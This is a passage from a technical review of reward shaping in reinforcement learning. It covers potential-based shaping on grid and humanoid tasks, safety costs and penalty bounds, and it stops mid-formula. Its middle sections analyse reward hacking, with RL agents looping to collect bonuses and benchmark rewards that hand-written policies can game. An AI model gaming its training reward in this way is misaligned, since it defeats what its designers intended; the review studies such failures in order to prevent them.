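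These death rates are exploratory, because Khabibullaev and Dandekar preregistered 15 comparisons of learning speed and a test of view size, but no comparison of deaths. The difference between the straight-line potential and no shaping is still large, at 39 percentage points with the smaller view (95% interval 30 to 48). The number of deaths may have risen even more than the death rate, because an agent that dies early fits more episodes into 500,000 steps than one that wanders until time runs out.

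Lowering the potential near lava to warn the agent did not reduce early deaths. In one condition, Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the straight-line potential by 0.118 in every cell next to lava. The early death rate was 56.3%, compared with 53.3% without the warning. Entering such a cell reduced the agent's reward by about 0.12, but stepping from there into the lava added the same amount back, because the final potential was still zero. The warning also penalised the only way through the lava, because that gap has lava beside it.

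*Reward Machines* (2020) describes the same side effect in an office task, where an agent must deliver coffee without breaking any decorations. With negative potentials, the agent gets a shaping reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee and 1.0 for breaking one afterwards.

Some designers drop the zero rule, even though this can change the optimal policy. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero potentials in final states because zero potentials there would give every episode that misses the goal the same return, however close the agent came. On the lava grid, giving a lava cell the potential that matches its distance would remove the large reward for dying.

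### Faster learning with more deaths

The main measure in the grid study was the area under the success curve, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when an agent learns early and keeps succeeding. The table gives averages over ten runs. A run counts as never having learned if its final success rate was below 10%.

| Task and view | Potential | Area under success curve | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early deaths |
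|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | none | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.225 |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | straight-line | 0.45 | 0.61 | 3 | 0.533 |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | shortest-path | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.289 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | none | 0.44 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.187 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | straight-line | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.582 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | shortest-path | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.430 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | none | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0 | – |
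| Wall, 5 × 5 | straight-line | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0 | – |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | shortest-path | 0.65 | 0.68 | 3 | – |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | shortest-path, shifted | 0.61 | 0.76 | 2 | – |

On the lava grid, the shortest-path potential improved on no shaping by 0.27 with the larger view (p = 0.0499, which is borderline) and by 0.35 with the smaller one (p = 0.007). It also beat the straight-line potential, by 0.39 and 0.34 respectively. These were registered comparisons, corrected for multiple testing. The straight-line potential did not differ detectably from no shaping.

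The unshaped agents' failures show why the route mattered. In the first 50,000 steps, 61% of their episodes ended in lava, but after about 100,000 steps most failures were timeouts. In 88% of those timeouts, the agent had learned to avoid the lava but never found the gap and crossed the lava line. The shortest-path potential rises along the route through the gap, whereas the straight-line potential also rises when the agent approaches the lava elsewhere.

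The potential that most improved learning also increased early deaths, more than doubling them with the 5 × 5 view. On a physical machine, the slower-learning unshaped agent might be better, but comparing final success rates would not reveal the additional early deaths.

Shaping can also slow learning. With the wall and the 7 × 7 view, agents learned about equally well with either potential or none, since the unshaped agents already scored 0.89. With the 5 × 5 view, the straight-line potential lowered the area under the curve by 0.12 (p = 0.002, in a registered comparison). The shortest-path potential lowered it by 0.29 on average, but its runs varied so much that the difference was not significant (p = 0.22). Khabibullaev and Dandekar also ran a planned test of whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less. They counted the steps from crossing the line to reaching the goal and found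 no such effect, though the intervals were wide.

The study used one configuration of PPO on two small grids, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other tasks. It also tested a bonus that was not potential-based, and no run with that bonus learned either task.

### Runs that got stuck in loops

The average for the shortest-path potential on the wall grid combines two very different outcomes. Seven of the ten runs with the 5 × 5 view learned the task well. The other three never learned it, and their agents moved in loops until time ran out in almost every episode.

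The per-step rewards suggest a cause. The shaping reward splits into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part measures progress. The second is positive whenever the potential is negative, even if the agent turns on the spot or bumps into a wall. At the start, where Φ = −1, it is 0.01 per step. Over 324 steps this totals 3.24, more than three times the largest possible task reward. After discounting, the total is only 0.96, slightly less than the shaping sum of 1 on any path to the goal, so standing still is never optimal. In the three failed runs, however, a timed-out episode collected about 2.5 to 2.8 in total reward before discounting, compared with 2.1 for an episode that reached the goal.

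Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except in final states. The potential then ran from 0 at the start towards 1 near the goal, and standing still brought a small penalty. If the per-step reward had caused the loops, they should have disappeared. But two of ten runs still never learned, and the agents looped about as often as before, in 47% of test episodes compared with 41% earlier.

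The shift also weakened the reward for reaching the goal, because the last step now subtracted a potential close to 1. An agent that happens to reach the goal after 200 steps gets a task reward of 0.44 and a shaping reward of about −0.92 on that step. That may be why progress was slow. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten runs still succeeded in fewer than 5% of training episodes, compared with three runs before the shift.

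All the results on loops are exploratory, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar designed the repair after seeing the failures. They suggest two other possible causes but tested neither. A critic with a small view may be unable to learn V − Φ because it cannot see how far away the goal is. Automatic reward rescaling may also interfere with the shaping.

### Adding a constant to the potential

The failed repair drew on Müller and Kudenko's *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, which showed that adding a constant to a potential can determine whether an agent learns within its budget, although the optimal policy stays the same. If the designer adds c to the potential of every non-final state, each ordinary step's reward falls by (1 − γ)c and the last step's reward falls by c. The return of every episode that ends in a final state falls by exactly c,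 so the ranking of policies does not change.

The constant matters because of the estimates the agent starts with. Suppose every entry in a Q-learning table starts at Q₀. The first update raises an action's estimate only if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

Ideally, this holds for steps to a higher potential and fails for all others. If each step has a task reward of −1 and Q₀ is 0, even a good step may fail the test, and the agent then avoids it. Müller and Kudenko remove this mismatch by choosing the constant added to the potential so that ordinary steps gain b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r. In this example b is 1, so with γ = 0.95 the designer has to add −20 to the potential.

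Müller and Kudenko tested the rule with Q-learning on a grid, using different starting values and two ways of writing the task reward. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent converged to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the rule. When every step gave a reward of −1, the matching constant was again the best choice, but some runs got stuck for the same reason as in the lava. With potentials around −20, any ending to an episode gives a shaping reward of about 20, and they counted running out of time as an ending. The stuck agents kept returning to places where an earlier episode had timed out.

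In two standard control tasks with neural networks, the direction of the shift mattered more than its exact size. In the first, the agent balances a pole on a cart, each step gives a reward of 1, and the episode ends if the pole falls. Shaping with b at or below zero made learning faster, but with any positive b the agent kept the pole up for almost no time. The formula suggests that this happened because setting b to 1 with γ = 0.99 lowers all potentials by 100, so the agent receives about 100 for letting the pole fall. In the second task, a car has to climb out of a valley and each step gives a reward of −1. Here b = 1 worked best, because the designer wanted the episode to end early.

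Müller and Kudenko also derive limits on the potential for tasks with a reward only at the goal. If the estimates start at 0, the potential should stay above 0 and below the goal's reward. Reaching the goal then looks good immediately, and any other ending looks bad. The potentials on the lava grid ran from −1 to 0, which broke the lower limit. After the shift by 1, a step into lava from the halfway point would have given the agent a reward of −0.5 instead of 0.5. This might have reduced the early deaths, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the shifted potential only on the wall grid, where nothing kills the agent.

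### Easier tuning on a humanoid robot

Positive potentials have their own drawback, because they can penalize small improvements. If a step raises the potential by less than about (1 − γ)Φ, its shaping reward is negative. With γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 1% of the current potential. A step on the grid easily exceeds it, but a step by a robot that adjusts its joints a hundred times a second often does not.

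Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, found that training was unstable with the discounted formula. They used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, which trained faster and more stably but gave up exact policy invariance. The departure is small and easy to calculate:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The undiscounted difference in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), is the sum of two parts. The first, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is proper potential-based shaping. The second, (1 − γ)Φ(s′), is an ordinary reward for being in a high-potential state, at 1% of full strength when γ is 0.99. *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (2026), which trains a simulated infant to roll over, still takes the shortcut of leaving out γ and multiplies the undiscounted difference by 100.

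Jeon and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds and turning rates. The baseline rewarded the robot for following the commands and penalised it for falling and for straining the motors. They then added terms for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs. In one version the robot received these terms directly at every step, and in another they served as potentials, so the robot received only the change in them from one step to the next. They ran each version and the baseline ten times.

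Earlier studies, mostly on small problems, had reported much faster learning with potentials. On the humanoid, the gain was marginal. All three versions reached similar performance, and the potentials led to slightly higher baseline rewards slightly sooner. Results with potentials also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct terms and 2.03 for the baseline. *Reward Machines* had already reported, similarly, that shaping sped up Q-learning on grids but did not help in tasks with continuous positions and speeds.

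The potentials helped most with tuning. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. When they raised the weights of the direct terms, the robot ran less well to satisfy them. The term for an upright torso did the most harm, because a runner has to lean and sway. Performance was much less sensitive to the weights of the potentials. Even at the tuned weights, the robot trained with direct terms held its body at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the requested height, while the one trained with potentials settled at 0.639 metres, which was better under the baseline reward.

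The potentials still affected how the robot moved. With the baseline alone, it tended to run with its legs turned inward, probably because this helped it avoid falling early in training. The habit persisted and often made it fall in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping removed this gait. An exact potential cannot change how the gait ranks against others, so shaping presumably helped by steering the robot away from the habit before it set in.

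This tolerance makes tuning weights by trial and error safer, because a badly chosen weight is less likely to change what the robot ends up doing. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) lists potential-based rewards among the ways to make reward terms easier to shape. Direct terms are still used, however. *FORGE* (2026), a humanoid controller, trains on a weighted sum of them for speed, step timing and posture.

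### Shaping a safety cost

A designer can also apply a potential to a cost, hoping the agent will learn sooner what to avoid. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) tried this in *RECREG* with a method that trains two policies. A task policy seeks reward, and a backup policy learns only to avoid breaking a safety rule. If the task policy proposes an action that looks too risky, the program carries out the backup policy's action instead.

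The cost is 1 for breaking the rule and 0 otherwise, so it is as sparse as a reward that comes only at the goal. The rules can also depend on what happened earlier. One of them requires an agent that enters a certain kind of cell to reach another kind within ten steps and wait there. To keep track, the program uses an automaton, a small machine whose state q records how far the agent has gone towards breaking the rule. The shaped cost is

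C′ = C + γv(q′) − v(q)

Goodall and Belardinelli compared two choices of v on a grid task whose automaton had 22 states. The first, which follows the method in *Reward Machines*, gives higher values to states closer to a violation, so the agent incurs a cost as soon as it moves towards one. This made learning slightly unstable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. The second sets v to the number of automaton steps needed to get back to the starting state, which encourages the agent to finish whatever the rule requires and return to normal. With this version, the agent learned more steadily and reached the best result.

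The contrast was sharper with a simpler method, Q-learning on the reward minus a weighted cost. The first potential made training collapse to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward, while the second improved both safety and reward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the collapse to the balance between reward and penalty in such methods, which a small change in the cost can upset.

For this simpler method, the first potential should not have changed the optimal policy, so the collapse looks like a failure of learning. The second potential's success is harder to interpret because Goodall and Belardinelli define v as infinite once the agent has broken the rule, and the theorem covers only finite potentials. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from a heavier penalty for violations. The comparison also uses learning curves from only one grid task, which is too little to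 show that one choice of potential is better in general.

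## Bonuses that change the best policy by accident

A potential that meets the theorem's conditions can slow an agent down or increase its deaths during training, but only other kinds of bonus can make the wrong behaviour optimal. This can happen when the designer adds a bonus to draw the agent towards the goal and the agent finds a way to collect it without going there. The result is reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on the training reward but poorly on what the designer wanted.

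### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy under one reward could make it worse under another. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. For a given environment and set of policies, the pair of rewards is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

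J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0, although the second robot's work is worth twice as much to the owner. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible.

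With shaping, J₁ is the shaped return and J₂ is the task return. In the A-B-C task, the bonus for entering B makes the pair hackable when the goal is worth 1. Shuttling between A and B has a higher shaped return than walking through B to the goal (about 5.3 against 1.81) but a lower task return (0 against 0.81). With a correct potential, no policy can have a higher shaped return than another but a lower task return.

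Skalse and colleagues proved that this standard is very hard to meet. If the set contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's expected return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it, after discounting. Adjusting the probabilities of a policy's actions can shift these weights slightly in many directions. Outside those two cases, some small shift raises one return and lowers the other.

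A bonus can therefore be hackable even if it keeps the optimal policy, because it may reorder the policies below the optimum. This matters for agents that stop learning before reaching it. But the definition concerns what could go wrong, and Skalse and colleagues call it conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, which compares the trained policy with a base policy such as typical human driving. The training reward must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the training reward produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

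### A bonus for progress with no charge for retreat

The best-known case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which a simulated agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for heading towards the goal and no penalty for heading away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back.

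Lecture slides from the University of Toronto show the problem with an example of a few squares. The agent receives −1 for each step, 100 for reaching the goal, and a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 on every round trip. Without discounting, it can collect more reward by repeating this forever than by taking any route to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step in the wrong direction, the agent loses 2 on every round trip instead.

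Discounting can keep a bonus like this harmless. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth (2 − 0.99)/(1 − 0.99²), or about 51, so the goal is still the better choice. With γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 500, which is more than the goal. Raising the discount factor to make the agent plan further ahead can therefore make a harmless bonus harmful.

The same thing happens with any measure of progress. Suppose the bonus is the rise in some quantity Φ, and nothing when Φ falls:

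F = max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

On a closed loop the agent ends where it began, so the rises and falls in Φ add up to zero. The bonus keeps the rises and drops the falls, so every loop on which Φ varies has a positive total. If a lap takes L actions and brings a bonus of g on its first action, repeating it for ever returns

g + γᴸg + γ²ᴸg + … = g/(1 − γᴸ)

Khabibullaev and Dandekar used this bonus as a control in their grid experiments, measuring progress by straight-line distance to the goal. Stepping back and forth between two cells takes six actions, because the agent must turn round twice. The agent collects a bonus of at most 0.118 per lap. With γ = 0.99, repeating the loop forever is worth up to 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as the return for reaching the goal.

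The bonus can draw the agent away even when it is next to the goal. Entering the goal earns at most 1 for the task and 0.118 for progress. Forever repeating a loop of turning around, walking one cell away and coming back is worth about 1.9, since the first bonus arrives on the sixth action.

None of the 20 runs with this bonus, ten on the lava grid and ten on the wall grid, learned the task. When the trained agents always took their preferred action, they revisited earlier states in almost every episode. Episodes that ran out of time collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for the potential built from the same distances. Stepping back and forth between two cells for 324 actions would have earned only about 6.4, so the agents probably walked longer loops, which waste fewer actions on turning.

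The looping agents also died less often than any others. In the first 500,000 steps on the lava grid, 7.7% of their episodes ended in lava, compared with 22.5% for agents with the same view but no shaping. Judged by deaths alone, the bonus would have looked like the safest reward in the experiment.

An agent can gain reward by going in circles even without a bonus for distance. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of feedback on a racing agent's behaviour might have prevented it from going around in circles.

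### Bonuses and costs for every step

Some designers add the same amount b to every step, as a bonus for staying upright or a charge for wasting time. Over an episode of N steps this adds

b(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

In a task that never ends, a constant bonus b at each step adds the same total, b/(1 − γ), to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that can end, the total depends on how long the episode lasts, so a positive b favours longer episodes and a negative b favours shorter ones.

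Very small bonuses are enough to cause delay. An agent one step from a goal worth R receives b + R if it finishes and b/(1 − γ) if it stays away for ever. Staying away is better when

γb/(1 − γ) > R

With γ = 0.99 and a goal worth 1, this holds for any bonus above about 0.0101 per step. A bonus of about one percent of the goal's reward can change the best policy because the agent can collect it hundreds of times.

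A penalty on each step can lead the agent to end the episode by failing. On the lava grid, a large enough step penalty makes walking into lava optimal. A smaller one leaves reaching the goal optimal but can still mislead an agent that has never reached it. At 0.01 per step, the total penalty after discounting is about 0.96 for wandering until the time limit and about 0.10 for dying on the tenth step. The designer would have to add a penalty of about 0.95 for dying on that step just to make the two outcomes equal.

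A one-time bonus, such as a reward for picking up a key, avoids this accumulation. But it can still change which of two routes the agent prefers, as Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*.

### Faults in published driving rewards

These errors are easy to find in small grids, but published rewards for complex tasks contain similar ones. Knox and colleagues audited 19 papers on driving by reinforcement learning, including all those they found in leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from venues devoted to driving. They examined ten in detail, usually by writing to the researchers.

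They applied eight checks. Four detect definite faults: shaping without a safety argument, rankings that contradict what people agree on, too much tolerance for risk, and loopholes that a trained agent exploits. The other four detect warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

Besides the 13 papers that clearly used shaping, another two arguably did. Knox and colleagues studied eight papers with shaping in detail. Only two of them acknowledged using it, and only one discussed the harm. In that paper, cars in a racing game failed to take the best line through the track, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the centre.

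The check for risk asks how often a car may crash before it would be better to leave it parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point satisfies

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Suppose the reward is 10 for a successful trip, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Driving then has a higher expected return than staying parked if the car crashes on fewer than half of its trips, so even a 49% crash rate is better than parking. To lower that threshold to one crash in 100,000 trips, the designer would have to make the crash penalty about 100,000 times as large as the reward for a successful trip.

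Knox and colleagues calculated this point for the nine rewards where this was possible and compared the results with accident statistics. None of the nine required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's in the United States. Even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as their rough estimate for such drivers. One of the nine was for a racing game, where the comparison is unfair, but the other eight were for ordinary driving. Small collision penalties are the direct cause, and bonuses for progress can make the problem worse, because a car that crashes halfway has already collected half of them.

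Readers of these papers often could not tell whether the reward caused a policy's bad behaviour. In most of the eight papers with shaping, the researchers compared trained policies by measures other than return. A car that crashed often might have learned badly or learned exactly what the reward favoured. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

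### Reward code written by language models

Language models now write reward functions as code, and they make some of the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 descriptions of grid tasks, had it write a reward function for each, and trained PPO agents on the results. In DoorKey, a task where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach the goal, one generated function added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, collected a high reward and solved the task in only about 5% of episodes.

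The threshold for delay explains this result. Wang and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so an agent does better by never reaching a goal worth 1 if it can keep averaging more than 0.0101 in bonuses per action. An agent that spends a third of its actions on turns still averages 0.013.

They call this failure reward flooding. The other common failure was code that misread the environment, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

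To repair the functions, Wang and colleagues first trained an agent for 500 episodes. If the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded in fewer than 20% of episodes, a program sent the language model a warning that the agent might be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. The model then rewrote the function, for up to three rounds. The table gives success rates at the end of training, in percent, averaged over ten runs.

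| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After diagnosis | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Diagnosis greatly improved results on the two tasks with keys and doors, where the subgoals are obvious and agents rarely succeed without help. On the other two tasks, agents trained without shaping did better on average than those trained with shaping, even after the shaping was repaired.

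Much of the improvement came from telling the model what usually goes wrong. When the model received only the success rate, the average reward and a request to do better, the agents reached 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When it also received a general list of common failures, they reached 87.6% and 70.7%. The specific warnings may have helped further, but the remaining differences were not statistically significant.

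Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the list and a full description of the environment before their first attempt at each of the two tasks. Diagnosis raised the average in five of the six cases, but none of the gains remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A better initial prompt could therefore have prevented many of the errors that diagnosis fixed.

The alarm for reward hacking also caused problems. In a small test on KeyCorridor with three runs per version, agents reached 100% success without the alarm and 71% with it, probably because it prompted the model to rewrite functions that were working. Simulated running tasks have no definition of success, so the measured success rate was always zero. The alarm therefore went off in every round, and the model kept removing useful parts of the reward.

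### When the test is wrong too

Wang and colleagues could detect flooding because a grid program can determine with certainty whether the agent reached the goal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines tasks in which success is harder to measure. It compares six published methods in which a language model proposes rewards, policies are trained on them, and the model revises the rewards based on the results. The researchers also tested 30 design choices from such methods, and only four clearly helped. One was to keep the version of the policy that scored highest on its own training reward, instead of the last version.

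Policies could score highly without doing what people wanted. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so in the way they expected. Of 67 policies trained on simulated humanoids, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To find out whether a quirk of the learning process was to blame, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned similar scores, which showed that the benchmark reward itself was hackable.

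In another simulation, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. The trained policy scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

Watching the robots did not reliably expose such problems. The correlation between human ratings of task completion and benchmark scores was 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 for care tasks and 0.26 for humanoids. Force and speed are hard to judge from a video. An AI judge also scored clips in which the outcome was not visible, which the researchers discovered only by watching the clips themselves. With two raters, the study is too small to measure how common these failures are, but the hand-written policies prove that the humanoid reward can be gamed.

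### Would a careful designer notice?

Designers can reply that they would notice an agent going in circles. The driving audit partly supports them. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the published rewards, and they suspect that the researchers had already removed them by trial and error. Designers would also probably notice a bonus that ruins every run, like the one on the grid, when they first checked the success rate.

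Errors that speed up learning are much harder to notice. Suppose the best driving policy scores 100 on the real task, and a bonus for staying in the centre of the lane makes a policy that scores 90 optimal instead. After a day of training, the agent with the bonus scores 88 and the agent without it scores 70. The bonus looks helpful at that point, and the recordings show the car driving well. The agent without the bonus might score higher after a week, but the designer has no reason to train it for that long.

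Stopping early can also hide a failure that would appear later. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward first rose with the training reward, then suddenly collapsed while the training reward kept rising. They also cite Pan and colleagues, who built flawed rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

Knox and colleagues suggest a check that works at any stage of training. The designer takes a recorded drive with a fault, changes it as little as possible to remove the fault, and calculates the return of both versions. If the faulty version has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole, even if the learning curve looks good. Someone has to recognise the fault first, so for a robot that touches people, the designer would need to record contact forces as well as video.

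## Penalties and safety margins that change the best policy on purpose

If the best policy under the task reward is unsafe, the designer has to make a different policy optimal. Most designers start with a penalty for the unsafe event, such as a collision. The penalty can teach an agent not to collide, but it usually leaves no safety margin.

### Why a collision penalty leaves no margin

Suppose a robot arm has to move its hand past a pillar. It receives a small negative reward for each step and a penalty for touching the pillar. A path that clears the pillar by 1 mm and one that clears it by 50 mm both avoid the penalty, but the first is shorter, so the best policy passes as close to the pillar as it can without touching it. Doubling the penalty doesn't change this, because neither path incurs it. A larger penalty widens the gap only if the agent sometimes collides by chance, for instance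 because the pillar moves unpredictably. Even then, the gap needs to account only for the accidents that happen in training.

Skimming a pillar works as long as the pillar stays the size it was in training. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) tested what happens when the pillars are larger. A simulated Franka Panda arm had to reach a goal behind two pillars, placed so that at least one blocked the straight line to each goal. The policy received the hand's position and velocity and the goal's position, but nothing about the pillars. The agent could learn the pillars' usual positions by trial and error because they were the same in every episode. It could not observe their radius, which was 30 mm throughout training, or their random drift of up to 15 mm.

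Hao added a penalty for being close to a pillar. If d is the horizontal distance in millimetres from the hand to the pillar's surface, the penalty at each step is

1.5 × ((80 − d)/80)² for d between 0 and 80

Each pillar adds its own penalty, which applies only at heights the pillar reaches. The penalty is 1.5 inside the pillar and zero more than 80 mm away from it. The agent loses about 1.15 per step at 10 mm and 0.24 at 48 mm. Roboticists call this an artificial potential field, but it isn't potential-based shaping, because the agent gets nothing back when it moves away from the pillar.

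The new optimum should lie inside the 80 mm zone. The penalty curve flattens towards the edge, so moving the last few millimetres outward barely reduces the penalty but still adds time to the detour.

### Hidden pillars that grew after training

Hao trained 30 agents with the proximity penalty and 30 without it, then tested each on 50 goals with pillars of six sizes. Safe success means reaching the goal without touching a pillar. The table also includes agents with no proximity penalty but a much larger collision penalty.

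| Proximity penalty | Collision penalty per step | Runs | Clearance at 30 mm radius | Safe success at 30 mm | At 40 mm | At 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.2 | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| no | 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| no | 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| no | 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |

At the pillar radius used in training, the agents with and without the proximity penalty were about equally successful (p = 0.44), so a designer who tested only on the training task would have seen no reason to add the penalty. Enlarging the pillars by just 5 mm cut safe success without the penalty to 69%, while the agents with the penalty stayed above 88% at every size.

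Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 or 50, to 5 or 10, did not produce a reliable margin. At the largest radius, only one of the ten runs with a penalty of 5 and two of the ten with a penalty of 10 reached at least half of the goals safely, compared with all 30 runs with the proximity penalty. The penalty of 10 reduced collisions at the training radius from 6.5% to 1.0%, but agents in most runs still passed too close to the pillars to cope with larger ones. Hao tested only these two values at length, so a still larger penalty might work.

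Giving agents the position of each pillar and their distance from its surface did not help either. In Hao's tests, agents with this information but no proximity penalty still collided in 83% of episodes at the largest radius. This suggests that the reward was the main problem, because these agents had the information they needed to keep away. Two other learning algorithms gave similar results, with clearances of about 8 mm without the proximity penalty and 54 to 64 mm with it.

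The margin made the path about 19% longer, 0.57 metres instead of 0.48. It also made some goals harder to reach. At the training radius, the agents with the penalty never collided but failed to reach 5.7% of the goals, mostly at the far edge of the goal area. Doubling the weight of the proximity penalty widened the clearance to 68 mm, but three of ten runs never learned to reach the goal. Halving the weight cut the clearance to 25 mm, and collisions at the largest radius rose to 43%.

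Agents with the proximity penalty also learned to avoid collisions sooner. Hao tested them every 15,000 steps, and the typical run had no collisions from the first test onwards. Without the penalty, nine of the 30 runs were still colliding when training ended at 150,000 steps, and the others typically needed 120,000 steps to stop. These figures do not include collisions that happened between tests, while the agents were exploring.

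The margin is fixed because the policy cannot observe the pillars' radius. The hand follows the same path whatever their size, so each extra millimetre of radius reduces the clearance by a millimetre. At a radius of 55 mm, the average clearance was down to 22.9 mm and 5.3% of episodes included a collision. The study also covers only one simulated task with one layout. The hand could pass through the pillars, and the study did not count collisions with the rest of the arm, so the collision rates are weak evidence about a physical robot.

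### How large a penalty has to be

Hao let the hand pass through the pillars because, in early trials, a collision ended the episode and the agents without the proximity penalty ended up colliding every time. They probably did so because a collision subtracted only 0.2 from their reward and stopped the losses from further steps, just as a large step penalty made lava attractive.

*ROSARL* works out how large a penalty has to be to rule this out. It considers tasks without discounting in which every episode ends either safely or in an unsafe state. The argument compares the most an agent could gain by taking a risk with the least it would lose:

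- R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step, and D is the longest average time that any policy takes to end an episode. Two policies can differ by at most about (R_max − R_min)D in the rewards they collect along the way.
- C is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the chance of an unsafe ending. With a penalty of size P, the less safe policy loses at least CP more than the safer one.

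The safer policy is therefore better whenever CP is larger than (R_max − R_min)D. This means that the reward for entering an unsafe state has to be below

(R_min − R_max) × D/C

*ROSARL* defines C over all pairs of policies, so C would be zero whenever two policies were equally safe. The argument works if C covers only pairs that differ in safety.

The required penalty grows when the agent has less control. If every move succeeds, C is 1. In a four-state example, *ROSARL* varies the probability p that a move goes the wrong way, and C is 1 − 2p. At p = 0.4, C is 0.2, so the penalty has to be five times as large as when every move succeeds, for the same D.

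For many tasks, this is far more than necessary. In the earlier example, a goal worth 1 is twelve steps away, lava is three steps away, and the step penalty is 0.2. Walking to the goal returns −1.4 and walking into the lava returns −0.6, so the lava is the better choice. To reverse this, the designer has to lower the reward for the step into the lava from −0.2 to below −1. The formula gives −12 or less, since the rewards range from −0.2 to 0.8 and D is at least 12. *ROSARL* also states that any smaller penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe, but this example contradicts that claim, because a reward of −3 is enough. The formula is better understood as giving a penalty that is sufficient for any rewards within the given range.

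An agent doesn't know D or C when it starts, so *ROSARL* has it estimate the penalty as it learns. The program tracks the highest and lowest values the agent has assigned to any state and uses the difference as the penalty each time the agent enters an unsafe state. In a simulated navigation task where any collision ended the episode, agents trained this way failed far less often than agents trained with a standard algorithm or with either of two methods that limit the expected cost of collisions. However, they collected less reward and took long detours. The method also treats every unsafe ending as equally bad, whether the agent breaks a vase or injures a child.

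### Discounting and very large penalties

With discounting, a distant disaster matters less, so the penalty has to be larger still. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in a deterministic task with n states and no negative rewards, a penalty of

r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

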